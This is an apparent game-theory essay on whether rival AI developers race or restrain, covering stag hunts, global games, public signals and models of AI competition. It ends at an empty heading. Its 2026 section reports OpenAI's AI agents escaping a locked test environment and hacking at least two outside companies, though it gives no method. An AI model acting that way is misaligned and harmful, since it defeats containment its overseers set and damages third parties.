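A conditional promise achieves much less than an unconditional one. If each developer promises to restrain as long as the other does, both keep their promises even when both race. Anthropic's commitment to match its competitors' risk reduction has this form. If two such promises are sincere and common knowledge, they establish that the developers are in a stag hunt and not a prisoner's dilemma, but a stag hunt still has two equilibria, one in which both restrain and one in which both race. An agreement that takes effect for both at a stated moment, once both have signed,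 would settle which one they play, provided that it is binding.

### RAND's case for common knowledge of the risks

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organization RAND, applies similar reasoning to the United States and China. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. In the report's model, two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one will develop AGI first. If either accelerates, both risk being harmed by a catastrophe.

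Suppose coming first is worth 100 and coming second is worth 40. At equal speeds, each country has a 50 percent chance of coming first, but a country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has only a 30 percent chance. Accelerating therefore raises a country's chance of coming first by 20 percentage points. Since first place is worth 60 more than second, this is a gain of 12. If the catastrophe loss is below 12, each country accelerates whatever the other does, and they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 12, they are in a stag hunt.

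In the notation used here, p is the lowest probability of a rival's restraint at which a country is willing to hold back. In this model it equals 12 divided by the catastrophe cost, so p is 0.6 for a cost of 20 and 0.4 for a cost of 30. Mutual restraint is stable when the cost exceeds 12, but p falls below 1/2 only when the cost exceeds 24. A country that holds back alone still bears the full cost of its rival's acceleration, so restraint is never worthwhile against a rival that accelerates, however great the danger.

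Abraham and colleagues argue that the two countries' incentives would align if both judged that the risks outweigh the rewards. But the countries could act on that judgment only if they could establish common knowledge of the risks and verify each other's commitments. This claim is plausible, but their model doesn't prove it, because it assumes that both countries already have the same information and assess the risks alike. They leave incomplete information to future work. The electronic mail game comes closer to a proof, at least for costs between 12 and 24. Abraham and colleagues also treat each country as a single player that directs its companies, so their argument applies to rival companies only by analogy.

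Common knowledge of the risks is also a demanding condition because it can limit how much people disagree about them. Monderer and Samet proved that if two people start from the same prior beliefs, and their probabilities for some event are common p-belief, those probabilities can differ by at most 2(1 − p). Neeman (1993), in *A Note on Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs*, tightened the limit to 1 − p. If two chief executives started from the same prior beliefs, and their estimates of the chance of a catastrophe were common 0.95-belief, those estimates would differ by at most 5 percentage points. Executives who publicly disagree by more than that either started from different prior beliefs or don't take each other's statements at face value.

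### What AI developers made public in 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Rivals can easily miss or doubt a laboratory's private test result, but every major developer could assume the others had heard about this incident, so it probably did more for common knowledge of the risks than confidential briefings would have. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training, and he later told a podcast, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development". The pause was an action, but OpenAI took it for its own reasons, and Altman's remark gave an opinion about what might become necessary without promising anything.

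On July 28, a week after the disclosure, employees of several rival developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports 1,134 signatories on the first day, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was among them. Willison (2026) reports a later count of 1,324 that included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies.

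A list of names that anyone can read is close to a p-evident event. An engineer who privately favored a slower pace could have believed that few people at rival companies agreed, and the letter corrected that belief for everyone at once. But it made only a preference common knowledge, the preference for having the option to slow down. MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) quotes the signatories asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools to slow development "if it ever becomes necessary". A company could endorse that request and still intend to race. Most of the signatories were also employees with no authority to pause anything.

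In September, Amodei went further in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argues for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon voiced support (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*). All four can slow their companies down, and they spoke in public, where each could expect the others to notice. So it became close to common knowledge among the heads of four American developers that they all favored a slower pace. At most, their support expressed an intention to slow down if the others did.

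Fudenberg and Koh still see an obstacle, because each firm may expect that if it slows down, its rival will press ahead. In their model, racing and pacing are both equilibria at intermediate levels of risk, even though both firms know the risk and observe each other's progress. Agreeing on which equilibrium is better may well help firms reach it, but the other equilibrium remains. Some listeners will also have doubted the speakers' motives. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms, and a developer that shares this suspicion has reason to discount what its rivals say.

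Pacing has a difficulty that a pause doesn't, because it is a matter of degree. Morris and Shin study players who can choose any point along a line and mainly want to match each other. Suppose two developers choose their speeds this way, and one observes the danger exactly while the other gets a report that is wrong with a small probability ε. Both would like to go slowly when the danger is serious and quickly when it is slight. But the first developer allows for the chance that its rival has the wrong report, so it makes the gap between its slow and fast speeds slightly smaller than its rival's gap. The rival does the same. Each gap must then be a fraction of the other, so both must be zero, and both developers go at one fixed speed whatever the danger. This holds even though the danger is common (1 − ε)-belief. The result is less stark if a developer also benefits directly from its own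 caution, as it probably would. Still, a shared speed that adjusts to the danger requires much better public information than a choice between stopping and continuing.

Anthropic's later decision to delay the initial training of its next model until January was different because Amodei announced it as settled and didn't make it depend on what rivals did. Rivals only had to believe the announcement, without guessing what Anthropic expected them to do. But nothing bound Anthropic to the delay. A rival that believed Amodei could count on a few weeks of restraint in one part of Anthropic's work, and from January it would again have to guess what Anthropic expected.

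## How does public information shift the outcome?

So far, each developer in the global game has learned about the danger only from its own private signal. Real developers also read the same incident reports, government evaluations and news stories. Each of these is evidence about both the danger and what the rival now believes, because the rival has read it too. The evidence about the rival's beliefs can matter several times as much as the evidence about the danger.

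### Adding a public signal

Suppose both developers see a public signal y, equal to θ plus an error, and each knows that the other sees it. Each also has its own private signal x. The errors are independent and normally distributed, and every value of θ was equally likely beforehand. Economists measure a signal's accuracy by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance (the squared standard deviation) of its error. The public signal has precision a and each private signal has precision b. If a = 10 and b = 100, the public signal is typically off by about 0.3 and a private signal by about 0.1.

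Setting c = 1 makes θ a fraction of the loss from being left behind. The earlier example with θ = 4 and c = 10 becomes θ = 0.4. The middle range runs from 0 to 1, and the cutoff without public information is 0.5.

A developer's updated estimate of θ is the average of its two signals weighted by precision, (ay + bx)/(a + b). In their survey, Morris and Shin look for an equilibrium in which each player takes the risky action, here restraint, when this estimate is above some cutoff κ (kappa). To find κ, consider a developer whose estimate is exactly κ:

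1. Its private signal must be κ + (a/b)(κ − y). The rival uses the same cutoff, so it races if its own private signal is below this number.
2. The developer expects the rival's private signal to be κ. The variance around this expectation is 1/(a + b) + 1/b, where the first part is the remaining doubt about θ and the second is the rival's error.
3. The gap between what the rival needs and what the developer expects it to have is (a/b)(κ − y). Divided by the standard deviation from step 2, this comes to √γ(κ − y), where γ = a²(a + b)/(b(a + 2b)). The rival therefore races with probability Φ(√γ(κ − y)).
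4. Restraint pays κ if the rival restrains and κ − 1 if it races, so its expected payoff is κ − Φ(√γ(κ − y)). At the cutoff this has to equal the 0 from racing.

The cutoff therefore solves

κ = Φ(√γ(κ − y)).

If y is 0.5, κ = 0.5 is a solution, as before. If y is lower, a developer at the cutoff has a private signal above y. It infers that its own signal is probably too high and that its rival's is probably lower, so it no longer thinks its rival's signal is equally likely to be above or below its own.

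If a = 10, b = 100 and y = 0.3, the report suggests that the danger is slight. Then γ is about 0.52, κ is about 0.58, and a developer needs a private signal of about 0.61 to restrain. If the report served only as evidence about θ, it would raise this requirement from 0.50 to only 0.52, because it gets just one-eleventh of the weight in each estimate.

The rest comes from the rival's expected reaction. If the rival ignored the report and still restrained at any private signal above 0.50, the developer would need a signal of 0.52 to restrain. But a rival that reads the report also needs 0.52, which makes it more likely to race, so the developer needs 0.54. The rival can work this out too, so the requirement rises to 0.55, then 0.56, and continues in ever smaller steps until it settles at 0.61.

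An alarming report has the opposite effect. The last column of the table gives each developer's chance of restraint when θ is 0.4.

| Public signal y | Private signal needed, from the report's content alone | Private signal needed in equilibrium | Chance of restraint if θ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (reassuring) | 0.52 | 0.61 | 2% |
| 0.5 (neutral) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 16% |
| 0.7 (alarming) | 0.48 | 0.39 | 53% |

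The content of the alarming report alone would raise each developer's chance of restraint from 16 to 21 percent. The developers' expectations about each other raise it to 53 percent. Even then, one restrains while the other races about half the time, because their private errors are independent. They would reliably restrain together only after a more alarming or more precise report.

Morris and Shin use the term "publicity multiplier" for the ratio of the full effect to the effect of the content alone. In this example, the multiplier is about 5.5 near y = 0.5, and it would be about 40 if the public precision were 30 instead of 10.

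The public signal also pulls on the developers' beliefs about each other's beliefs. Suppose the public signal y is 0.3 and a developer's private signal is 0.6. The developer's own estimate of θ is 0.57, but it expects its rival's estimate to be 0.55, because the rival also takes the public signal into account. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, prove that every further level of belief about belief lies closer to the public signal. In this example, the estimate falls to 0.42 by the tenth level and keeps falling towards 0.3.

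There is some empirical evidence for this effect. Morris and Shin note in their survey that when major participants in financial markets brief hundreds of people on one conference call, prices move more than when they brief each person separately. They also cite an indirect test by the game theorist Michael Chwe. Advertisers pay an exceptionally high price per viewer during the Super Bowl, where each viewer knows that a huge audience is seeing the same advertisement. Chwe guessed in advance which products people buy partly because others do, such as beer or the Apple Macintosh. He found that the makers of these products pay the premium for large audiences, while the makers of products like batteries do not. The test depends on how he sorted the products, and consumers choosing a beer face lower stakes than AI developers. Still, the difference is hard to explain by audience size alone.

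### When both outcomes return

The equation for κ has one solution for every y as long as its right-hand side never rises faster than its left. The steepest slope of Φ is 1/√(2π), so the condition is √γ/√(2π) ≤ 1, or γ ≤ 2π (about 6.28). Below this limit, iterated elimination of dominated strategies again leaves only one strategy. Above it, the equation has three solutions for some values of y.

With b = 100, γ passes the limit once a exceeds about 33. A public signal about a third as precise as the private ones is therefore enough to make two outcomes possible again, where private uncertainty had left only one.

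At a = 40, for example, γ is about 9.3, and for y = 0.5 the solutions are near 0.13, 0.50 and 0.87. The middle one is unstable, since a small shift in expectations leads away from it. In the equilibrium with the lowest cutoff, a developer restrains if its private signal is above about −0.02, while in the one with the highest cutoff it restrains only if the signal is above about 1.02. If θ is 0.4, private signals almost never fall outside this range, so the developers almost always both restrain or both race, depending on which equilibrium they expect.

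There are three equilibria only when y lies between about 0.47 and 0.53. Just outside that interval there is one, but a small change in the news can reverse it. With y = 0.45, a developer needs a private signal of at least 1.12 to restrain, so both race at almost any θ in the middle range. With y = 0.55, the threshold falls to −0.12, so both restrain almost everywhere in that range. The content of the news alone would have moved the threshold only from 0.52 to 0.48.

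Precise public information can therefore move both developers together in either direction. Each has private evidence, but each also expects its rival, who sees the same report, to give it heavy weight. A developer that went against the report because of its private evidence would probably be acting alone. The report can have this effect even when it is wrong. If θ is 0.4, a public signal with a precision of 40 will quite often come out at 0.55, which would be enough to produce mutual restraint. An error of the same size in the other direction would produce mutual racing even at a θ of 0.6, where the developers would probably have restrained if they had relied on private signals alone.

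How precise a public signal must be to produce multiple equilibria depends on how precise the private signals are. In a working paper, Hellwig (2000) objected that Morris and Shin's result on currency attacks was not robust. He argued that if information approaches perfect common knowledge by becoming more accurate, multiple equilibria remain as long as some valuable public information exists. The published version, *Public information, private information, and the multiplicity of equilibria in coordination games* (Hellwig, 2002), states that as both kinds of signal become more accurate, the equilibria of the game with common knowledge return if the variance of the public signal shrinks faster than the square root of the private variance. For example, if the private variance falls by a factor of 100, the public variance has to fall by more than a factor of 10.

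The Morris–Shin condition gives almost the same rule. When the private precision b rises from 100 to 10,000, the critical value of the public precision a rises only from 33 to about 351, or 3.5 percent of b. So the global game gives a single prediction only if developers' private knowledge is much more accurate than what they know in common, and small uncertainty alone isn't enough. Hellwig also showed that his condition determines when common p-belief approaches common knowledge, which lets the developers coordinate on either outcome.

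Even below the limit, a public signal can have a large effect when it is nearly worthless as evidence. Suppose b is 10,000 and a is 200, so that the public signal gets only 2 percent of the weight in each estimate and there is one equilibrium. If y is 1/3, the cutoff is still about 0.70. A developer at the cutoff has a private signal of 0.705 and expects its rival's to be 0.698, slightly below the 0.705 that the rival needs. The gap is tiny, but the developer can predict its rival's signal to within about 0.014, so even this gap gives the rival a 70 percent chance of racing. (Morris and Shin's survey gives a cutoff of 0.7 for a public signal half as precise, with a = √b, but its formula yields about 0.57 in that case.)

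### Whether more public information is better

Morris and Shin (2002) ask whether a group gains from more precise public information. In their model, each member of a large population picks a number and wants it to be close both to θ and to the numbers that others pick. The weight on matching others is r, which lies between 0 and 1. Matching others is zero-sum, so only closeness to θ affects the group's total payoff.

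In equilibrium, each player gives the public signal a weight of a/(a + (1 − r)b). With a = 10, b = 100 and r = 3/4, this is 29 percent, although the signal's value as evidence would justify only 9 percent. Players have good reason to give it the extra weight, since the public signal is the better guide to what others will do. But any error in it then shifts everyone's actions in the same direction.

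More precise public information can therefore leave the group worse off. With b = 100 and r = 3/4, the average squared distance between the players' numbers and θ is 0.0100 without a public signal and 0.0133 with a public signal of precision 12.5. Morris and Shin call public information a "double-edged instrument" and advise officials facing a well-informed public to publish more only if the information can be very accurate.

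Svensson (2006) replied in a comment, also called *Social Value of Public Information*, whose subtitle describes the original paper as "actually pro transparency, not con". He kept the model and examined its parameter values. Extra public precision hurts only if a is below (2r − 1)(1 − r)b, which is never more than one-eighth of b. In the example, the loss starts to fall once the public precision passes 12.5. It returns to 0.0100 at a precision of 50 and falls to 0.0068 at 100, where public and private signals are equally precise. Svensson thought it extremely unlikely that a central bank, with its large research staff, would be eight times as noisy as a single private forecaster.

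In a reply, Morris, Shin and Tong accepted these conclusions but added two cautions. If r is close to 1, the public signal must be nearly as precise as the private ones to be better than no public signal. The public signal may also share the private signals' errors. In their example, a central bank has two sources, one of which contains an error already present in everyone's private information. The bank can publish its best estimate, which combines both sources, or leave out the source with the shared error. If the two sources are equally accurate, publishing the best estimate produces a loss of 0.39, compared with 0.35 for leaving that source out. Svensson preferred a version in which the source has half as much of the shared error, which reduces the loss from publishing the best estimate to 0.20.

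Both cautions apply to AI. A developer's staff can examine its models directly, while outside evaluators often see much less, so Svensson's point about the resources of central banks doesn't automatically apply to them. And if an outside evaluator uses the same tests as the developers, a flaw in those tests will affect both the public report and the private estimates, so the report will seem to confirm what everyone already believed.

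The zero-sum contest is a poorer match for AI developers, because when one restrains, a rival that also restrains gains c, and nobody loses an equal amount. In *Transparency of Information and Coordination in Economies with Investment Complementarities*, Angeletos and Pavan (2004) studied a case of this kind, in which investment by some people raises the return for others. If the interdependence is weak enough to leave only one equilibrium, more precise public information always makes the group better off, even if it makes total investment more volatile. People in this model give public information too little weight, because each ignores how much others would benefit from closer coordination. But more precise private information can do harm by making their choices harder to align.

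When the interdependence is strong, Angeletos and Pavan find the same threshold effect as in the developers' game. Precise public information creates two stable equilibria. The value of this precision depends on which equilibrium people expect, and somewhat less precise information can help if they expect the bad one.

Making public information less precise would help AI developers only in part of the middle range. Suppose a = 40, y = 0.5 and each developer expects the other to race. A much less precise public signal would restore the single cutoff of 0.5. If θ was well above 0.5, developers would then probably restrain instead of racing as before. Below 0.5 they would race anyway, and they would lose the chance to coordinate on restraint that precise public information gives them.

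All these comparisons count only the developers' own payoffs. People outside the companies would bear much of the harm from an AI disaster, so they may prefer that developers overreact to an alarming report, and they have more to fear from a falsely reassuring one.

### Incident reports as public signals

The incident reports that AI developers published in 2026 fit this model fairly well. Some rivals may have learned little from OpenAI's July disclosure about its escaped agents, because their own tests had already shown similar behavior, but the disclosure could still affect them. Morris and Shin observe that markets react strongly even when central bankers state the obvious, because a public statement also changes what people expect of one another.

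How much such a report reveals about θ depends on the cause of the incident. Developers train their models in broadly similar ways and rely on similar barriers to contain them. If agents escaped because of a weakness in those common methods, every developer has reason to raise its estimate of the danger. If one company set up a test carelessly, its rivals learn mostly about that company and might even feel reassured about their own systems. When a report describes what happened but not why, rivals have to guess the cause, so the report is a low-precision signal however shocking the incident was.

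Several reports can add up to a precise signal. If four reports each have a precision of 10 and their errors are independent, together they have a precision of 40. With b = 100, any one report leaves a single equilibrium, but all four together can restore more than one, depending on their average. If the average is 0.5, the outcome depends on what the developers expect of each other. If it is 0.7, there is only one equilibrium, and both developers restrain at almost any θ in the middle range. Reports that share a source of error, such as the same kind of test, add less precision.

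An incident can also be evidence of a rival's strength. Agents that can break out of a locked environment and into other companies' systems are dangerous but also very capable. A competitor that had underestimated OpenAI might conclude that holding back would leave it further behind. In the model, a report of the incident then raises c as well as θ.

An alarming report can lead to racing if it raises c as well as θ. In the game with tiny private errors and no public signal of any weight, the cutoff is c/2, so both developers restrain when θ = 6 and c = 10. If a report leads both to revise θ to 7 and c to 15, the cutoff rises to 7.5 and both race, although both now think the danger is greater. Such a report favors restraint only if it raises θ by a larger proportion than c.

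News about c, like news about θ, has a stronger effect when it is public. A developer that becomes more afraid of falling behind is more likely to race, and the company that published the report knows this and has to allow for it. In November, Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for automated research. The filing probably had more of this effect than a typical incident report, because it was mainly news about capability and rivals could draw conclusions about danger only indirectly.

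A rival's strength doesn't always favor racing, however. OpenAI already knew how capable its agents were, so its disclosure may have changed only its competitors' cost of being left behind, c. If a competitor's c rises from 10 to 14 while OpenAI's stays at 10, the risk-dominance cutoff for a shared θ rises from 5 to about 5.8. But the competitor may instead conclude that OpenAI has a comfortable lead and that holding back would lose it only 6. If this becomes common knowledge, the cutoff falls to 4.2, because the competitor can count more on OpenAI's restraint.

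## Does competition between AI developers fit the model?

No published paper appears to solve a global game for AI developers. Whether the cutoff at c/2 applies to them depends on how well their competition meets its conditions: two dominance regions, strategic complements, stakes that are similar or differ in known ways, and private information about a common danger. Several economists and philosophers have modeled AI competition for other purposes, and their models differ on most of these conditions.

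### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that each choose a speed of development at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, a disaster can occur at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, or the rate at which disasters occur, stays the same or rises as the gap above the threshold widens.

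Until then, a firm with capability A₁ and a rival at A₂ earns profits at the rate e^(αA₁ − βA₂). Its profits rise at the proportional rate α as its own capability grows, and fall at the smaller rate β as its rival's capability grows. Firms discount future profits at the rate r. Pacing means moving along the threshold at speed g, so no risk arises.

Fudenberg and Koh condense the risk into one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make a race from the threshold worth exactly as much as it is under the actual, possibly rising, hazard. Two comparisons then produce their cutoffs:

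- If both firms race instead of pacing, each moves faster by 1 − g. The rival's extra progress cancels part of the benefit, so profits grow faster by only (1 − g)(α − β). Below this hazard, both firms prefer racing together to pacing together.
- If the rival races no matter what, a leader that races instead of pacing keeps the whole benefit of its extra speed, which is (1 − g)α. Below this hazard, it prefers to race against such a rival.

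The table gives the result for firms that look only at the current state of the race, with the cutoffs for α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing, but no permanent pacing from a tie on the threshold |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing, but not racing in every situation |

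These are the three ranges of the stag hunt, where θ corresponds to the effective hazard minus the lower cutoff, and c to the distance between the cutoffs, (1 − g)β.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle range with an effective hazard of 0.9 and r = 3. The leader starts on the threshold at 0.20 and its rival at 0.10. If the leader paces while the rival races, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. If the rival then keeps racing and the leader has to race too, pacing first yields the leader 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start, so the leader races. If the rival instead paces once the two are level, pacing first yields about 0.370, so the leader paces.

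The leader's choice therefore depends on what it expects the rival to do later. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know the hazard exactly. They show when each equilibrium exists, but not which one the firms will play.

Faster safety research, a higher hazard and more patient firms all shift the boundaries in favor of pacing. Suppose the hazard is 0.9 at any distance above the threshold. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the cutoffs fall to 0.4 and 0.8, and the racing equilibrium disappears. But when the hazard grows in proportion to the distance, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can.

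### Progress that the rival sees late

AI companies use new models internally before they release them. In an extension by Fudenberg and Koh, a firm's progress earns profits, creates risk and becomes visible to its rival only after a lag L. A firm that secretly abandons pacing can then build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival reacts.

At intermediate risk, developers keep pacing because each expects its rival to race once it discovers a breach. This threat weakens as the lag before discovery grows, because the developer that breached already has a lasting lead by the time its rival responds. Pacing is sustainable only up to a maximum lag L*, at which racing secretly is worth exactly as much as pacing.

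With the same values of α, β, g and r, and a constant hazard of 0.9, L* is about 0.61. Over that time, a secret racer builds a lead of about 0.3. When its rival's faster models reach the market, the racer's profits are about 84 percent higher than they would have been under pacing. At a hazard of 0.6, L* is only about 0.09. Pacing can survive any lag if the hazard is 1 or higher, but it can't survive at all if the hazard is below 0.5.

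A shorter lag makes pacing possible in more cases, but mutual racing remains a Nash equilibrium at every lag, so firms that see each other's progress immediately may still race. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing an outside evaluator in each company to track internal research could shorten the lag.

### Why the cutoff at c/2 does not carry over

In the example, θ would be 0.4 and c would be 0.5. Under the static rule, slight private uncertainty about the hazard would lead both firms to pace, because θ is above c/2. Nobody has shown that the rule applies here, and there are several reasons to doubt that it does.

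In the global game, each player chooses once and cannot respond to the other's choice. A firm in the race can slow down, watch its rival and speed up again, so its risk depends on how far ahead it is. In the static game, a developer would need to believe there was a 20 percent chance (1 − θ/c) that its rival would show restraint. In the race, with the hazard held constant across head starts, a leader with a head start of 0.1 needs to be only about 17 percent confident that its rival will pace after catching up. With a head start of 0.2, it needs to be 48 percent confident, because it gives up more while it waits. With a head start of 0.3, it would rather race than let the rival catch up, even if it were certain that both would pace afterwards.

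Firms that observe each other can also make threats. Fudenberg and Koh consider strategies that depend on past conduct, such as pacing until someone stops pacing, then racing forever. If the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, such a threat can sustain pacing whenever pacing is at least as good for both firms as racing. In the example, this holds at any constant hazard between 0.5 and 1, whereas a c/2 rule would put the dividing line at 0.75. Firms that are patient enough can sometimes do better than pacing by taking turns at risky development, an option the two-by-two game leaves out.

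If the firms had private estimates of the hazard, each could infer the other's estimate from its speed, since a rival that slows down has probably seen something alarming. Over time, both firms would know much of what had been private, and precise public information can make both restraint and racing possible outcomes again.

In this model, too, more danger doesn't always favor restraint. A higher hazard at every distance favors it, but when tied firms are further above the threshold, a pause takes longer to bring them back to safety, and beyond a certain distance they prefer to keep racing. At a constant hazard of 0.9, this distance is only about 0.06, which two racing firms cover in about 0.12 units of time. If developers were unsure how far they had outrun safety research, rather than how dangerous each step was, the most worried might race because a pause seemed too late. The elimination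 argument would then have no upper region to start from.

### Would anyone restrain alone?

Few people doubt that a developer would race if the danger were slight. The existence of an upper dominance region, where the danger is great enough that a developer would hold back even if its rival raced, is much more controversial. The global game's prediction of restraint depends on this region.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that no catastrophe is bad enough to deter a developer in a race. Suppose a system costs 10 to deploy and is worth 100 if it is safe. Deploying it carries a 50 percent chance of a catastrophe in which each developer loses 1,000. The first to deploy expects 50 − 500 − 10 = −460. A developer that waits while its rival deploys expects −500, because it suffers the same catastrophe and gets no prize. Going first is therefore better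 by 40. If the loss is 10,000, the expected payoffs are −4,960 and −5,000, and the difference is still 40. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect".

The arithmetic is right, but it covers only one column of the payoff table. Tan compares being first with being second, which assumes that the rival will deploy if the developer doesn't. Suppose instead that both could wait, and that this was worth 0 to each. Then θ would be 460 and c would be 500, and a developer would wait if it saw more than an 8 percent chance that its rival would too. With the larger catastrophe, any chance above 0.8 percent would be enough. So a greater danger does deter a developer, but only if it thinks its rival might also wait.

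Tan would reply that there is no such hope. He distinguishes his model from that of Abraham and colleagues, in which countries choose their pace before the race begins. In Tan's model, the race is already under way and the rival accelerates by default. But that assumes what the rival will do, which is the open question in a stag hunt. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) makes the bolder claim that universal acceleration is the only equilibrium, even though mutual restraint would be better for everyone. Part of the argument is that leading actors regard falling behind as certain and immediate, but catastrophe as only probable and distant. A developer whose rival had also stopped would have much less reason to regard falling behind as certain.

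Tan's other argument, which is harder to dismiss, is that many developers believe they are more careful than their rivals. If a developer thinks its own system has a 60 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 50 percent, its advantage from going first rises from 40 to 150 if the loss from a catastrophe is 1,000, and to 1,050 if the loss is 10,000. Tan calls this extra incentive a "saviour premium". For such a developer, c grows faster than θ as the danger increases, so the upper region gets further away when it should get closer.

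Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a far more hopeful conclusion about states. In their model, two states either pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking. A safe win is worth 1. A state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, which costs both states C. Suppose that they are equally capable, that the loser gets nothing, and that there is little uncertainty about the technology. Their formulas then imply three ranges:

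- If C is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each copies the other.
- If C is above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races.

The upper range exists because a state that pauses alone still wins about 18 percent of the time in this model, and wins safely, which reduces the chance of catastrophe from 15 to about 12 percent. If C is large enough, that small reduction outweighs the better odds of winning that the state would have by racing. But a state that can still win during its own moratorium has slowed down rather than stopped. If pausing left it no chance of winning, its restraint would not reduce the risk of catastrophe, and the upper range would disappear.

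Much of the disagreement is over whether a developer can make itself safer by holding back alone. Tan assumes that it can't. In the two-strategy game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a disaster wipes out only the unsafe developer's payoff, so caution protects the developer that practices it, and safe development is the only equilibrium above a risk of about 92 percent. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, which falls between these two, a leader lowers the risk by slowing down because it sets the frontier. A firm that is level with a rival that never slows down can't lower the risk this way, so racing is still its best response however high the hazard is. Level firms hold back in the top region only because each can expect a rival that pulls ahead to slow down in its own interest. The model therefore predicts restraint without a true dominance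 region, but only if the firms trust each other's reasoning.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that a moratorium is becoming more likely, though they concede that competition still dominates. They cite expert statements, government action and opinion polls, which all suggest that people now see a greater cost in losing control of AI. This evidence indicates the direction of change, but not whether any government puts C nearer to 1.6 or to 8.9. Between those values, a moratorium is in a state's interest only if the other state joins.

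Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, questions the pessimism on different grounds, without claiming that a developer would benefit from stopping alone. She asks what prevents a mutual pause when Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk. They are powerful and have arranged difficult things before, and she doubts that they would fail to work out verification or win over others if they decided together to pause. Someone would have to persuade China's leader, but she sees no sign that anyone has seriously tried.

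Talk can help if the developers are in a stag hunt, but what the four have done since is only partly encouraging. On September 29 their companies, along with Meta and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), the accord provides for safety controls and audits but contains no penalties and no limit on how fast anyone develops. The companies coordinated, but their agreement leaves each of them free to race.

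### When a rival's pause is an opportunity

The elimination argument also requires restraint to be a strategic complement, meaning that a developer's incentive to hold back grows as its rivals hold back. A skeptic can object that a developer has the most to gain from racing when a rival pauses, because it could then take a decisive lead that was previously out of reach.

Suppose θ = 6 and c = 10, so that developers with tiny private errors would both restrain. Now add a bonus of 3 for a developer that races while its rival holds back. The gain from restraint falls from 6 to 3 if the rival also restrains, and stays at −4 if the rival races. In effect, θ is now 3 and c is 7. Mutual restraint is still an equilibrium when both developers know θ, but developers with tiny private errors now race, because θ is below the new cutoff of 3.5. With a bonus of 7, θ would be −1, and racing would be best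 whatever the rival did.

A large enough bonus turns the actions into substitutes, so each becomes less attractive when the rival takes it too. With θ = 12, c = 10 and a bonus of 15, a developer loses 3 by restraining if its rival restrains, but gains 2 by restraining if its rival races. Each developer wants to do the opposite of the other, as in the game of chicken, and there are two equilibria in which one races while the other holds back. The elimination argument for a single cutoff no longer applies.

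Gan estimates how much the bonus matters by modeling three laboratories that choose how much computing power to devote to making their systems more capable. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that serves their joint interest would extend it to 69 months and reduce the chance to about 4 percent. In Gan's baseline, the contest for commercial leadership explains more than nine-tenths of what drives the laboratories to the faster pace, and impatience and indifference to the harm done to rivals explain the rest.

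The figures are illustrative. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the contest so that the laboratories race as fast as he assumes they do. The pattern of responses is more informative. When one laboratory adopts the common rule alone, the others slow down too, but only part of the way, so restraint is a weak complement in this case. Gan adds that the responses depend on how the prize works and "need not reinforce restraint".

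Substitution can also arise without the prospect of a decisive lead. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that the advantage of moving first can push firms to deploy too early, but that a firm may also wait to learn from its rivals' experiments. Waiting is then more attractive when a rival goes ahead. This applies more naturally to product releases than to research pauses, since a company months behind at the frontier may have little use for a rival's lessons.

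Complementarity is most plausible when a lead brings higher profits without ending the competition. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader earns more, but its rival can always catch up if the leader slows down. If a short lead could become permanent, as Tan assumes, each developer would be much more tempted to exploit a pause by the other.

### Unequal developers

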